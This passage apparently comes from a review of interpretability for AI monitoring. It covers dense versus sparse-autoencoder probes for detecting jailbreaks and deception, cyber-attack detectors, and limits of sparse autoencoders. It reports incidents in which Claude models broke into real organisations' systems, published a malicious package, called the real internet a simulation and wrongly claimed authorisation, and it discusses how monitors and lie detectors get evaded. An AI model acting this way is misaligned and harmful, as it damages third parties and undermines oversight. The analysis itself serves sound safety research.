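Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that possible distinctions outnumber possible descriptions. Let *Z* be the set of internal states a model could be in at some point in its computation. Every yes-or-no distinction among those states corresponds to a subset of *Z*, the states for which the answer is yes. A description is a finite string of symbols in English, mathematics, code or a mixture. Finite strings are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so an infinite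 set has too many subsets to number this way. If *Z* is infinite, some distinctions therefore have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to anything with infinitely many possible states. An idealised thermometer whose column can be any length also has more sets of possible readings than there are descriptions, and this doesn't give it concepts that people lack. Almost all the undescribed sets are arbitrary collections of states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most possible distinctions aren't meaningful for the model, and they leave it as an empirical question whether trained models use any that lie beyond human concepts.

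Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store each number with limited precision. With *N* states there are 2^*N* subsets. Any subset can be described by listing its members, but most subsets have no short description. There are fewer than 2^*k* bit strings shorter than *k* bits, so fewer than one subset in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than *N*. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, *N* can be as large as 2^65,536, and a description of a typical subset would not fit in the observable universe.

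But a model can't use a typical subset, because it can use only the distinctions that its own machinery computes, and that machinery has a finite description. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Those 140 gigabytes, together with the phrase "the internal states from which this network ranks 'no' as the likeliest next word", pick out one subset exactly. Any representation that researchers locate also has a finite description, namely the procedure used to locate it. So no xeno-representation that anyone could find is among the distinctions that the argument proves indescribable. Any remaining difficulty would be that people might have a complete description and not understand it.

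### Four grades of unfamiliarity

The examples that Pierucci and colleagues give vary greatly in how far they are from human understanding. They fall into four grades, which are worth separating because evidence for a mild grade does not support an extreme one.

Some concepts have no name but are easy to state. One of the paper's inventions, the "echoid", is a representation that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of their spelling. The paper concedes that people could describe it completely. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) give a more practical example in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. An AI searches hospital, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger, and the cause turns out to be an undetected disease, which people would then only need to name.

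People can't state other concepts at first but can be taught them through examples and practice, as chess grandmasters were with concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can, with help, understand what lies just beyond their present understanding. Whether a concept belongs in this grade therefore depends on the learner, and a concept that a grandmaster can learn may be out of reach for a beginner.

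A concept may also have a description that is too long for people to use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. That definition has two clauses, but a model might use a distinction that takes 10,000. Even if each clause were clear, nobody could hold the whole definition in mind or quickly tell whether it covers a new case. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks it plausible that a language could have predicates like "grue" that people could not learn in practice.

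The most extreme possibility is that a model has a concept humans could not learn through any teaching or description. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI that makes maps and keeps revising its own methods, until its maps use geometry and symbols that no person could understand. Eklund considers languages without subjects and predicates, or without sentences that can be true or false. These are thought experiments, and it is hard to see what would confirm a real case. If no one has understood a representation so far, it might be permanently beyond humans, or humans might only lack the concept for now, as some ancient cultures lacked the number zero.

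Pierucci and colleagues do not always distinguish concepts that humans cannot represent from concepts that humans do not yet have. They introduce their claim as one about the first kind, but they define *X* by whether an adequate human concept is available, and they hope that people will eventually understand some of its members. On the weaker reading, which requires only that humans lack the concept now, *X* very probably has members, though some will leave it as people learn. Even on this reading, *X* is a problem for a monitor with a fixed list of concepts, because the monitor can miss a danger that is easy to state just as completely as one that humans cannot understand.

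### Long descriptions made of familiar parts

One objection is that people don't need a word for everything, because they can build descriptions out of concepts they already have. Hewitt and colleagues largely agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps in a long and cumbersome way. But they argue that relying on such descriptions is impractical. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time one came up, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

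In a sense, people can already describe all of a network's computation, because it consists of little besides numbers, sums and thresholds, which are human concepts. But a description in those terms doesn't help anyone decide whether the computation is dangerous.

Cappelen and Dever show that people can name a feature and use the name without learning anything about the feature. Their example is the word "gloobish", defined as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". The number of an unlabeled SAE latent is similarly uninformative. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people could solve this by deferring to the AI's own meaning, as laypeople can defer to experts on technical terms. Such deference may require respect for the other party's knowledge, and an AI may not have knowledge in the relevant sense.

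They also suggest building a bridge, which means settling for a human concept that resembles or overlaps with the alien one. "Violated expectation" would be such a bridge to the imagined feature that covers promises and cadences. This is a sensible way to communicate, but it is riskier in a monitor, because the label doesn't identify the cases where the two concepts differ. Composition therefore leaves little reason to call a model's distinctions inexpressible, but people still have to find a description short and accurate enough to act on.

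### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly foreign set of concepts makes no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he tied conceptual schemes to languages, so that two speakers have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. He asked what evidence could show that an activity was a language but completely untranslatable. To treat sounds as speech, a listener has to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions, often very specific ones, and Davidson thought this was unlikely to be possible without translating the words.

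A chain of interpreters doesn't help. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians report that they can translate Plutonian, a language nobody can translate into English. The English speakers still have to ask how they know that the Saturnians are translating, and whether they have understood the Saturnians' report.

Davidson also considered the proposal that a conceptual scheme is whatever fits the evidence of experience. He replied that a theory fitting all possible evidence is true, so a foreign scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He did not think anyone understands truth in a language independently of translation. He relied here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to produce statements like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence in the first.

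Davidson accepted that translation can partly fail, since one language may have predicates that match nothing in another. People can make sense of such gaps when they are local, because everything around them translates. To interpret a speaker, a listener must start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. The listener can then notice a mismatch, but nothing forces them to treat it as a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. Davidson concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that others' concepts were radically different from their own. He thought it equally wrong to announce that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme.

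If Davidson was right, Yudkowsky's picture of an AI with entirely alien thoughts is flawed, at least as a claim about thoughts. Davidson's argument is much less of a problem for the claim by Pierucci and colleagues. They expect a large *H* alongside *X*, so the gaps they describe could be the local kind that Davidson allowed.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that the argument rules out even a complete failure of translation. People might recognise an AI's activity as intelligent, for example because it is sorting objects, and still find that none of their own categories sort the objects the same way. Cappelen and Dever put more weight on the objection that Davidson's method needs a speaker with beliefs, desires or rational actions to interpret, and AI systems may have none of these.

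A follower of Davidson could accept this last point and conclude that such a system has no concepts, only internal states that cause its outputs. Eklund mentions a related doubt, that people may attribute contents to AI systems merely because it is convenient. In that case, Pierucci and colleagues would be wrong to call *X* a space of meanings. But their method locates representations by measurement and intervention rather than translation, so it could still reveal a state that changes what the model does and that nobody can describe. Such a state would be a problem for a monitor even if it did not count as a concept.

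## The case that a detector need only work, and the labels it still needs

A developer can measure how often a monitor catches its target without settling whether models use alien concepts. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has defended this pragmatic approach. He used to accept the common argument for reading models' internals that a deceptive AI could say whatever people wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. By 2025 he thought this argument held interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Tests of behaviour and tools for reading activations both have deep flaws. Showing that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is especially hard, because nobody knows how much of the model they would have to understand to rule one out, whether 90% or 99.99%.

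Nanda doubts that any method will be highly reliable against superintelligence (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) without a breakthrough. He would combine several imperfect safeguards. He thinks a safeguard that would fail against superintelligence is still worth having for the powerful but less capable systems that come first.

On this view, a monitor that reads activations is useful mainly because it may fail in different cases from one that reads text. If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 20% do. Two monitors that look for the same list of human concepts can both miss a danger that isn't on the list.

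### Dense probes against SAE probes

DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, applied this practical standard to its own research in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with some task outside interpretability. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They labelled a harmful request "harmful" even when the jailbreak worked.

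The training prompts came from two collections, HarmBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for ordinary, harmless instructions. The harmful training prompts included four kinds of jailbreak, and the final test used two other kinds. Both sets also included harmless prompts that looked harmful because they placed dangerous text inside an innocent request. In training, these requests asked the model to count the words in the text or to ignore it. In the final test, they asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words. The 3,850 test examples also came from different collections than the 4,046 training examples.

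The researchers trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They compared dense probes, which are ordinary linear probes that can use every number in the activation, with SAE probes, which use only a few chosen latents. They expected the SAE probes to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less able to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

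They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on fresh prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

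Some of the gap comes from information that the SAE loses. When the team fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A test on only familiar prompts would therefore have missed almost all of the loss.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. Or the model may have suitable concepts that the SAE learned badly. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents meaningful ones, so restricting a probe to latents doesn't steer it towards the meaningful ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

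The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they helped the researchers clean the data. The researchers noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences, which presumably stopped the dense probe from learning the same shortcuts.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of probe would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without. Choosing on validation data prevented them from trying many SAEs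 and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not raise the average score when examples were scarce or one class was rare. The validation data would have been misleading in two other settings, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary dense probe. The dense probe did better on average when some training labels were wrong and when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language. The researchers also found that simpler methods could reveal dataset flaws about as well as SAE latents.

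Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of their own result and other groups' negative results. They did not think their own result was enough by itself to justify the change. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour and debugging datasets.

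Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers cope better with new data when they depend on only a few concepts. Nanda replied that several kinds of evidence had changed his mind, and that such a large gap still suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

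Another commenter in that discussion suggested that the SAE might have found a concept of the model's own, "schmarmful intent", that matches the benchmark's concept of harmful intent in nearly every case. A dense probe trained on people's labels would then apply people's definition better, even if the SAE latent were a better guide to the model's behavior. The DeepMind test can't rule this out, because its labels describe the user's intent and not the model's response. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs to apply its own definition of harm, so the dense probe is the right tool. But someone monitoring the model's reasoning would want to know about "schmarmful intent".

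### Probes in production

The detectors for cyberattack requests that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini show what the pragmatic approach can achieve when people can supply good labels. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled short attack prompts, along with harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as asking how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The researchers mostly trained their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so the probes had to work on documents far longer than any in their training data.

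| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short window | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The simple linear probe missed almost every attack inside a long document, while the probe with ten-token windows missed only 3%. The windowed probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

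The researchers also combined the probe with Flash, as in Nanda's layered approach. They used the probe's result when it was clear and sent only the uncertain prompts, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The error was lower than for either one alone, though the estimates had wide error bars.

The results were much less reassuring when Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised each attack as a natural part of a story. The windowed probe missed 42% of these attacks. Another probe missed only 14%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. Training can also produce models that defeat activation monitors. Cundy (2025) warns in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that models trained against a lie detector may learn to evade it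 instead of becoming honest.

These error rates are still meaningful, because an expert can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. The researchers suspect that some of their labels are wrong, but they can check them.

### What a deception label presupposes

Labeling a model's statement as deceptive requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and no one can observe either directly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers lack such examples. All three worked on DeepMind's probe research, so this objection comes from supporters of the pragmatic approach.

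The objection is serious because the pragmatic approach judges a monitor by its error rate, which nobody can calculate without correct labels. Suppose researchers instruct a model to lie and label its answers as deceptive. A probe fitted to those answers might detect deception, or it might detect that the model is following an instruction to say something false or playing a character. A probe that detected any of these would score almost perfectly on the researchers' own data. The probes would give different results only on a model that deceived people for reasons of its own, which is the case that matters most and has the fewest confirmed examples.

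Some researchers instead study lying, which they define as a model stating something it believes to be false. They then don't need to establish the model's purpose, but they still need to know what it believes.

Marks gives an example in which more data of the same kind would not help. A model might tell people either what it thinks is correct or what *they* think is correct. Both policies give the same answer whenever the people and the model agree, so labels from those people cannot distinguish them. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing a model's thinking in situations like this, where no available data isolate the relevant thought. One participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice if developers put enough effort into creating the data. This seems right for simple factual questions, because experimenters can choose ones they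 know the people get wrong, but it is less convincing for questions that no person can answer.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an essay about strategic deception, raises a more basic difficulty. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and desires, whereas interpretability research describes the algorithm it runs. The two descriptions might match, with one internal variable for each mental state. Refusal comes close, since researchers have found a direction that reliably triggers a model's refusals. The essay calls such a match a "simple correspondence" and says there is little reason to expect one for every mental state.

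A model might represent the same fact in several ways and use a different one depending on how someone phrases the question. Deception might also consist of many simpler states in a complicated arrangement. In the hardest case, nothing inside the model corresponds to the mental state. A chess program that searches through possible moves knows, in a sense, that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the whole search process rather than in any single fact about the algorithm. The essay compares this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is.

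This is the reverse of the gap Pierucci and colleagues describe. Here people have the concept, but the model may have no single state that matches it.

A supervised probe can partly avoid this difficulty because it needs only a readable pattern that accompanies deception and is absent otherwise, even if the model has no variable for deception. But testing whether the pattern also accompanies deception in unfamiliar situations again requires cases with labels that people trust.

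Under the essay's definition, a strategically deceptive model would behave differently if it saw its situation differently. This excludes a model trained to say in all circumstances that the sky is green, and one that flatters every user out of habit. The essay also proposes studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires, such as modelling what other people believe, understanding one's own situation, pursuing long-term goals and reasoning out of sight. These occur often enough for researchers to collect examples without waiting for a model to scheme. But finding them would not show that a model was deceiving anyone, because a tactful and honest assistant would use most of them too.

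### Claude models that called the real internet a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how hard these labels can be to assign, even with a complete record of what a model did. It reports that three Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Each test asked the model to hack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

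In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One, belonging to a security company, leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as part of a simulation. In the July report, Anthropic took the reasoning largely at face value and wrote that Claude "believed" the registry was simulated. It considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

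Some weeks later, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew that explanation. It now thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers had gone back to the recordings and run several experiments.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results the model had received from the network, one at a time and without the surrounding context, they judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had judged only about 1% to be such evidence. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the situation stopped it from doing so.

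The researchers also replayed the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output stated that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

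In other replays, the researchers interrupted the model to ask whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

Anyone using this record to train a deception probe would have to label the model's statements about a simulation "honest" if it believed them and "deceptive" if it knew better. The private-note result supports "deceptive", though the effect was modest. The explicit statement about the live host supports "honest", because the model mostly stopped once the facts were beyond doubt. Neither label fits Anthropic's description of the behaviour as biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

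Anthropic also looked for the answer in the model's activations. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary prose (the section "Methods that search without labels chosen in advance" covers such tools). The model's reasoning called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the description contained some sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained none. Another tool measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a comparison sample).

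Anthropic regards these results as only weakly suggestive. The autoencoder's descriptions are sometimes fabricated, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise what the model was writing. The internal evidence needed as much interpretation as the model's words did, so it could not provide independent labels.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. This raises a different problem for a labeller, because the first answer might have been a lie, or the model might never have considered the matter until asked.

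Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor was a language model that read the full transcript, including the written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%.

The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Even when the researchers left out the instructions describing a hacking exercise and scored only the models' actions, the probe component of each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. One flagged turn is enough to end a session. Using these probes required no assumptions about what the model believed, because they detect hacking, which people can recognise and label.

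That is a success for the pragmatic approach, but the probes also flagged many turns from before the models reached the public internet, when they were hacking their assigned targets. Anthropic leaves the classifiers out of its cybersecurity tests for this reason. A monitor that flagged only bad faith would be more useful there, but such a probe would need examples of models acting in good faith and in bad faith, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

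## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE needs no examples labelled as good or bad faith, but it can help only if its dictionary has learned a latent for the difference. SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and researchers are unsure what that part contains. It might contain ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find, or structure that no dictionary of directions can represent.

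### Rare features and an error floor

Chris Olah drew the comparison with dark matter in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in a Claude model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops in the city. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the SAE found. He likened SAEs to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. Most features might be so rare that no SAE that is practical to train would find them.

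Rare features can matter for monitoring because a monitor is meant to catch rare events. If a model plans sabotage in one conversation in ten million, the features involved may be as rare as those for a particular coffee shop. Olah thought rare features matter less because they seldom come up, which is true for predicting ordinary text but not for monitoring.

Rare features alone would not obviously set a limit on SAEs, since a large enough dictionary would include them. But researchers at OpenAI found signs of a limit. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The error fell in a regular way as the number of latents *n* grew, but a formula fitted the results much better when it included a floor:

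error = *A* × *n*^(−*r*) + *B*

Here *A*, *r* and *B* depend on *k*, the number of latents active at once. As the dictionary grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but *B* stays the same. With the values fitted for GPT-4, *B* is about 0.18 when *k* is 128, so even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained.

The error floor is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues had not expected one. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, so covering a model's activations may get harder as models grow.

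### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the activation. They ran three open models on text, collected about 247,000 activations, fitted their formulas to 150,000 of them and tested the formulas on the rest.

They first predicted the size of the error by finding weights *a* that bring *a·x* as close as possible to ‖*x* − SAE(*x*)‖². For most SAEs, this accounted for 70–95% of the variation in error size, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. This suggests that the error contains undiscovered features of the ordinary kind. Suppose an SAE misses several features on perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength *s*. A missing feature then adds *s*² to the squared error when present and nothing when absent. In both cases, the amount added is *s* times the feature's current strength, which is a linear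 function of the activation. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is imperfect.

Next they predicted the error itself, all *d* numbers of it, using a *d* × *d* matrix *M*:

*x* − SAE(*x*) ≈ *Mx*

This accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. They call *Mx* the linear error and whatever is left the nonlinear error. The nonlinear share of the activation's total variation is:

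FVU(nonlinear) = Σ‖*x* − SAE(*x*) − *Mx*‖² ÷ Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and the matrix predicts 60% of its error. The linear part is then 0.15 and the nonlinear part 0.10. Suppose a much larger dictionary with the same number of active latents lowers the FVU to 0.18. If the new latents represent features that were previously in the linear part, that part falls to 0.08 and the nonlinear part stays at 0.10. The matrix now predicts only 44% of the error, because the entire reduction came from the linear part.

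Engels and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in the middle layers of the Gemma models. At a fixed number of active latents, the nonlinear share stayed about the same as dictionaries grew more than tenfold, though it fell a little in other layers. When they extrapolated to still larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear share, so some linear error would remain too.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" reports that large SAEs poorly reconstruct mostly the same tokens as small ones. A company that enlarges its dictionary should therefore expect the blind spots to stay mostly where they were. If the tokens on which a model weighs a dangerous action are hard for the small SAE, they will probably be hard for the large one.

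Linear predictability shows that the information in the error is easy to extract, but not that anyone can name it. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a matrix could copy the missing third number straight out of the activation. The whole error would then be linear, yet the matrix would not show that the number controlled a safety check.

### What the nonlinear part might be

If the nonlinear error differs from the linear error, SAEs trained on the two should give different results. Engels and colleagues took one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on nonlinear error did slightly worse, with an FVU of 0.59 against 0.54. A language model then wrote descriptions of the new latents and used them to predict where each latent would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points less accurate for the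 nonlinear error. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single original SAE. Many latents trained on the nonlinear error could apparently still be described about as well as the others.

When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error cannot all be noise that the model ignores. This result is an average over ordinary text, though, so it can't show whether a particular decision depends on the error.

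Engels and colleagues propose that SAE error has three sources:

error = missing features + dense structure + mistakes the SAE introduces

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that the linear error is probably mostly missing features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear error is probably mostly introduced mistakes. Dense structure is anything that a sum of a few directions cannot express. Introduced mistakes are errors in how the SAE represents features it already has. For example, the SAE might give a feature a strength of 2.6 when the true value is 3, because other features overlap with it.

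They checked this on artificial data made from an SAE's own reconstructions, whose features were all known in advance. Noise added to the data showed up almost entirely in the estimate of dense structure, and noise added to the second reconstruction mostly in the estimate of mistakes introduced by the SAE. However, the method did not work as expected on sums of random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged much as SAE latents are.

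In another experiment, they kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latents to use. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear share hardly changed. So if the SAE does introduce the nonlinear error, that error must come mainly from the dictionary's directions rather than from how the encoder picks among them.

These explanations imply different failures for a monitor. If the autoencoder is missing features, a danger may have no latent. If it introduces mistakes, a latent on the watch list may activate too weakly for a real case of deception to reach the threshold. Dense structure would be the hardest to deal with, because adding latents one at a time might never capture it.

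The amount of dense structure to expect depends on how literally one takes the idea that features are directions. In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguishes weaker versions of this idea from the strong claim that any mechanism in a model can usefully be broken down into linear directions, each with a specific function. Engels and colleagues assume only that *some* features are directions.

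### Dictionaries trained on one subject

If much of the error consists of missing features, a dictionary that has fewer subjects to cover should leave less error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models only on medical text (about 195,000 examination questions and similar items) and compared them with Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and their remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly.

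The medical SAEs' latents were also more specific, with some for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. The general SAE's latents active on medical text included ones for "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". A general SAE has to reconstruct all kinds of text, so a latent for a common word reduces its error more than a latent for a rare disease does.

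This is good evidence that a large part of the dark matter in general SAEs consists of ordinary features that the SAEs missed. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires. Their results don't establish this, because a nonlinear remainder persisted and nobody has a list of the required features to check against.

The practical suggestion for monitoring is to train dictionaries on text where trouble is likely, such as transcripts of agents working on computer networks. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on pre-training text lacked latents for refusal, whereas SAEs trained on chat data had them, so the choice of text matters. But choosing the text again requires people to predict what kind of trouble will occur. A dictionary trained on hacking transcripts may represent hacking in fine detail and still have no latent for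 a model quietly giving biased financial advice.

### Features shaped like curves and surfaces

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week form a circle, with Monday next to both Tuesday and Sunday. The circle needs two dimensions, and the position on it indicates the day. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

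In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah argued that multi-dimensional features are less of a threat to interpretability than they might seem. He considered it more fundamental that features combine by addition and that making a feature stronger only scales it up. A circular representation of the days of the week can satisfy both requirements. If features broke these rules, he wrote, researchers would have to start over. Csordás and colleagues found an example in small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, which stored sequences in layered, "onion-like" patterns that no linear subspace contains.

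In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved features in Llama 3.1 8B for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. To check whether the model uses these shapes, they moved an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday towards the one for Thursday, and the model's outputs changed smoothly.

An SAE could represent a circle with a small, dedicated group of latents that together span its plane, or with many latents that are each active on one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE and found a messy mixture, in which many partly redundant latents shared each curve. On the curve representing years, typical latents responded to the final digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The reconstruction can still be accurate, so this problem may not show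 up in the FVU.

How an SAE divides a representation among latents affects what a monitor can read. For example, a model might represent the likelihood that it is being tested as a position along a curve. A latent labelled "awareness of being tested" might be active only near the end of the curve that represents certainty. At moderate likelihoods, other latents would be active, perhaps with labels about doubt or software. Someone watching only the first latent would then see no activity, even though the SAE had captured all the information.

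Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup related latents by estimating, for every pair, how strongly the activity of one predicts the activity of the other after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. They grouped latents with strong links, whether positive or negative. The method recovered known shapes, such as those for temperature and colour. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. People could describe this feature once they saw it, so it was not beyond human concepts. The researchers regard grouping as an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to several things at once.

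Curved features might also make Olah's rare features harder to find. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an SAE as having a limited number of latents, which training allocates to whatever reduces the average error most. A simple on-off feature gains nothing from a second latent, but dozens of latents can each slightly improve the fit to a circular feature. If the circular feature occurs often enough, its fiftieth latent may reduce the average error more than the first latent for a rare feature would.

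In one model of how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scale, the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the error on a curved feature falls as *m*^−β when it receives *m* latents. If every feature is curved and β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with *N* latents finds grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times larger finds about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single very common curved feature took up nearly all the other latents.

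It is unknown whether real SAEs keep adding latents to curved features instead of learning rare ones. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real curved features are similar, they would use a limited number of latents and leave the rest for other features. If they aren't, a developer could make a dictionary many times larger without getting much closer to the rare features that a monitor needs.

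Curvature may also help explain the error floor. An SAE with few latents active at once approximates a curved surface with flat pieces, and the fit gets worse as the surface bends more sharply. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) analysed 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Measures of the activations' geometry were better than a layer's depth alone at predicting how quickly error falls as dictionaries grow.

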